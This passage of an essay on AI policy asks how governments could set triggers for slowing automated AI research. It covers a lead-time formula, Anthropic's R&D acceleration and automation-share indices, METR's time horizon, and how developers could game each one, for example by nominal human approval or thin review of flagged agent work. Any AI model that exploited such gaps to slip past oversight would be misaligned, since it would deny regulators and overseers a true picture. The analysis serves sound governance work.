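Several companies already had such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 had agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Since then they have kept their promises about safeguards better than those about stopping. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, and OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking skills. But in February 2026 Anthropic, where Karnofsky was by then working, dropped its original pledge to pause. OpenAI promises to respond to an unacceptable safety risk "including by slowing or stopping", but doesn't tie that promise to any particular measurement. A company that sets its own trigger can move it once stopping becomes expensive, so a reliable trigger probably has to be in a law or a treaty.

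Planners in other fields use triggers in an approach called adaptive planning. They adopt a first set of measures, choose indicators to monitor, and agree in advance which readings will bring in the next set. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, plans this way for London. It monitors sea level, among other things, and expects to decide by 2040 on a long-term replacement for the present Thames Barrier arrangements, to be ready by 2070. The agency could set the decision date by counting back the construction time from 2070 because the sea rises slowly and nobody can fake its level.

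The same calculation is much less comfortable for AI. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months to prepare, the trigger has to be at

2^(−*L*/*d*)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months and a response that takes two years, the government has to act at 1/64 of the dangerous level, when many people will call it a false alarm. If it has already trained inspectors and drafted the law, and can respond within a year, it can wait until 1/8. Cheap preparation is therefore worth more than its direct effect on the risk, because it lets a government set the trigger closer to the danger.

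### Three candidate triggers

A trigger must also be tied to something measurable. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that people may be unable to detect an explosive acceleration of AI research in advance or rule it out, and that existing indicators rely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress for a sustained period. In August 2026 it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and outsiders have criticised its evidence before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support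 its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't show how good the August evidence was.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

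Companies also have some choice in how they interpret tests of their models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, reports Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models are improving on a broad index of capabilities. If the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.86, just short of a doubling. If it starts with Opus 4.6, the factor is 4.28. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose the earlier starting point. Neither figure shows how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from extra chips or better ideas.

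Even if the pace of AI research is reported honestly, the warning might come late. In GovAI's model of fully automated research, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months. A government that waited for the doubling would have less than eight months before research was ten times as fast as today, and it would spend part of that time checking that the doubling had lasted.

The share of research that Claude leads gives an earlier signal. Anthropic's index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL5 in none of it (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

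The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. The company could change the result without lying by grouping the tasks differently. It might want a high figure to impress investors, but a low one if reaching 30% would trigger limits on its research.

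Outsiders could make this harder. Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It also plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators could grade a random sample of the tasks themselves.

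Two readings are too few to show how much time the index would leave to act. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach roughly 51% in February 2027. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, the same readings imply about 92% by then.

A high share doesn't necessarily mean fast progress, either. The Next Web reports that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, their work as a whole goes only about 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.6 + 0.04)).

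If AL5 were the trigger, a company could stay below it on paper by having somebody approve work that she barely looks at. Scientists from several countries have called for a red line against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. At Anthropic, automatic checks flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further review, and only about 50 reach a person.

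One advantage of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is that METR doesn't sell models. Developers could still game the measure, because they decide when METR gets access and could train models on similar tasks. The more immediate problem is that models have reached the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of that range. If officials considered 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work) dangerous and wanted a year's notice, they would have to set the trigger at 125 hours, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. That is nearly eight times the 16 hours reported for Mythos Preview.

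A law could require a developer to admit more auditors and report every month until an outsider can confirm that the developer is below the threshold. Companies would then have a reason to pay for harder tests. They could fairly object that a gap in METR's tests is not evidence of danger, so limits on the research itself should wait until a reading confirms that the developer is above the threshold.
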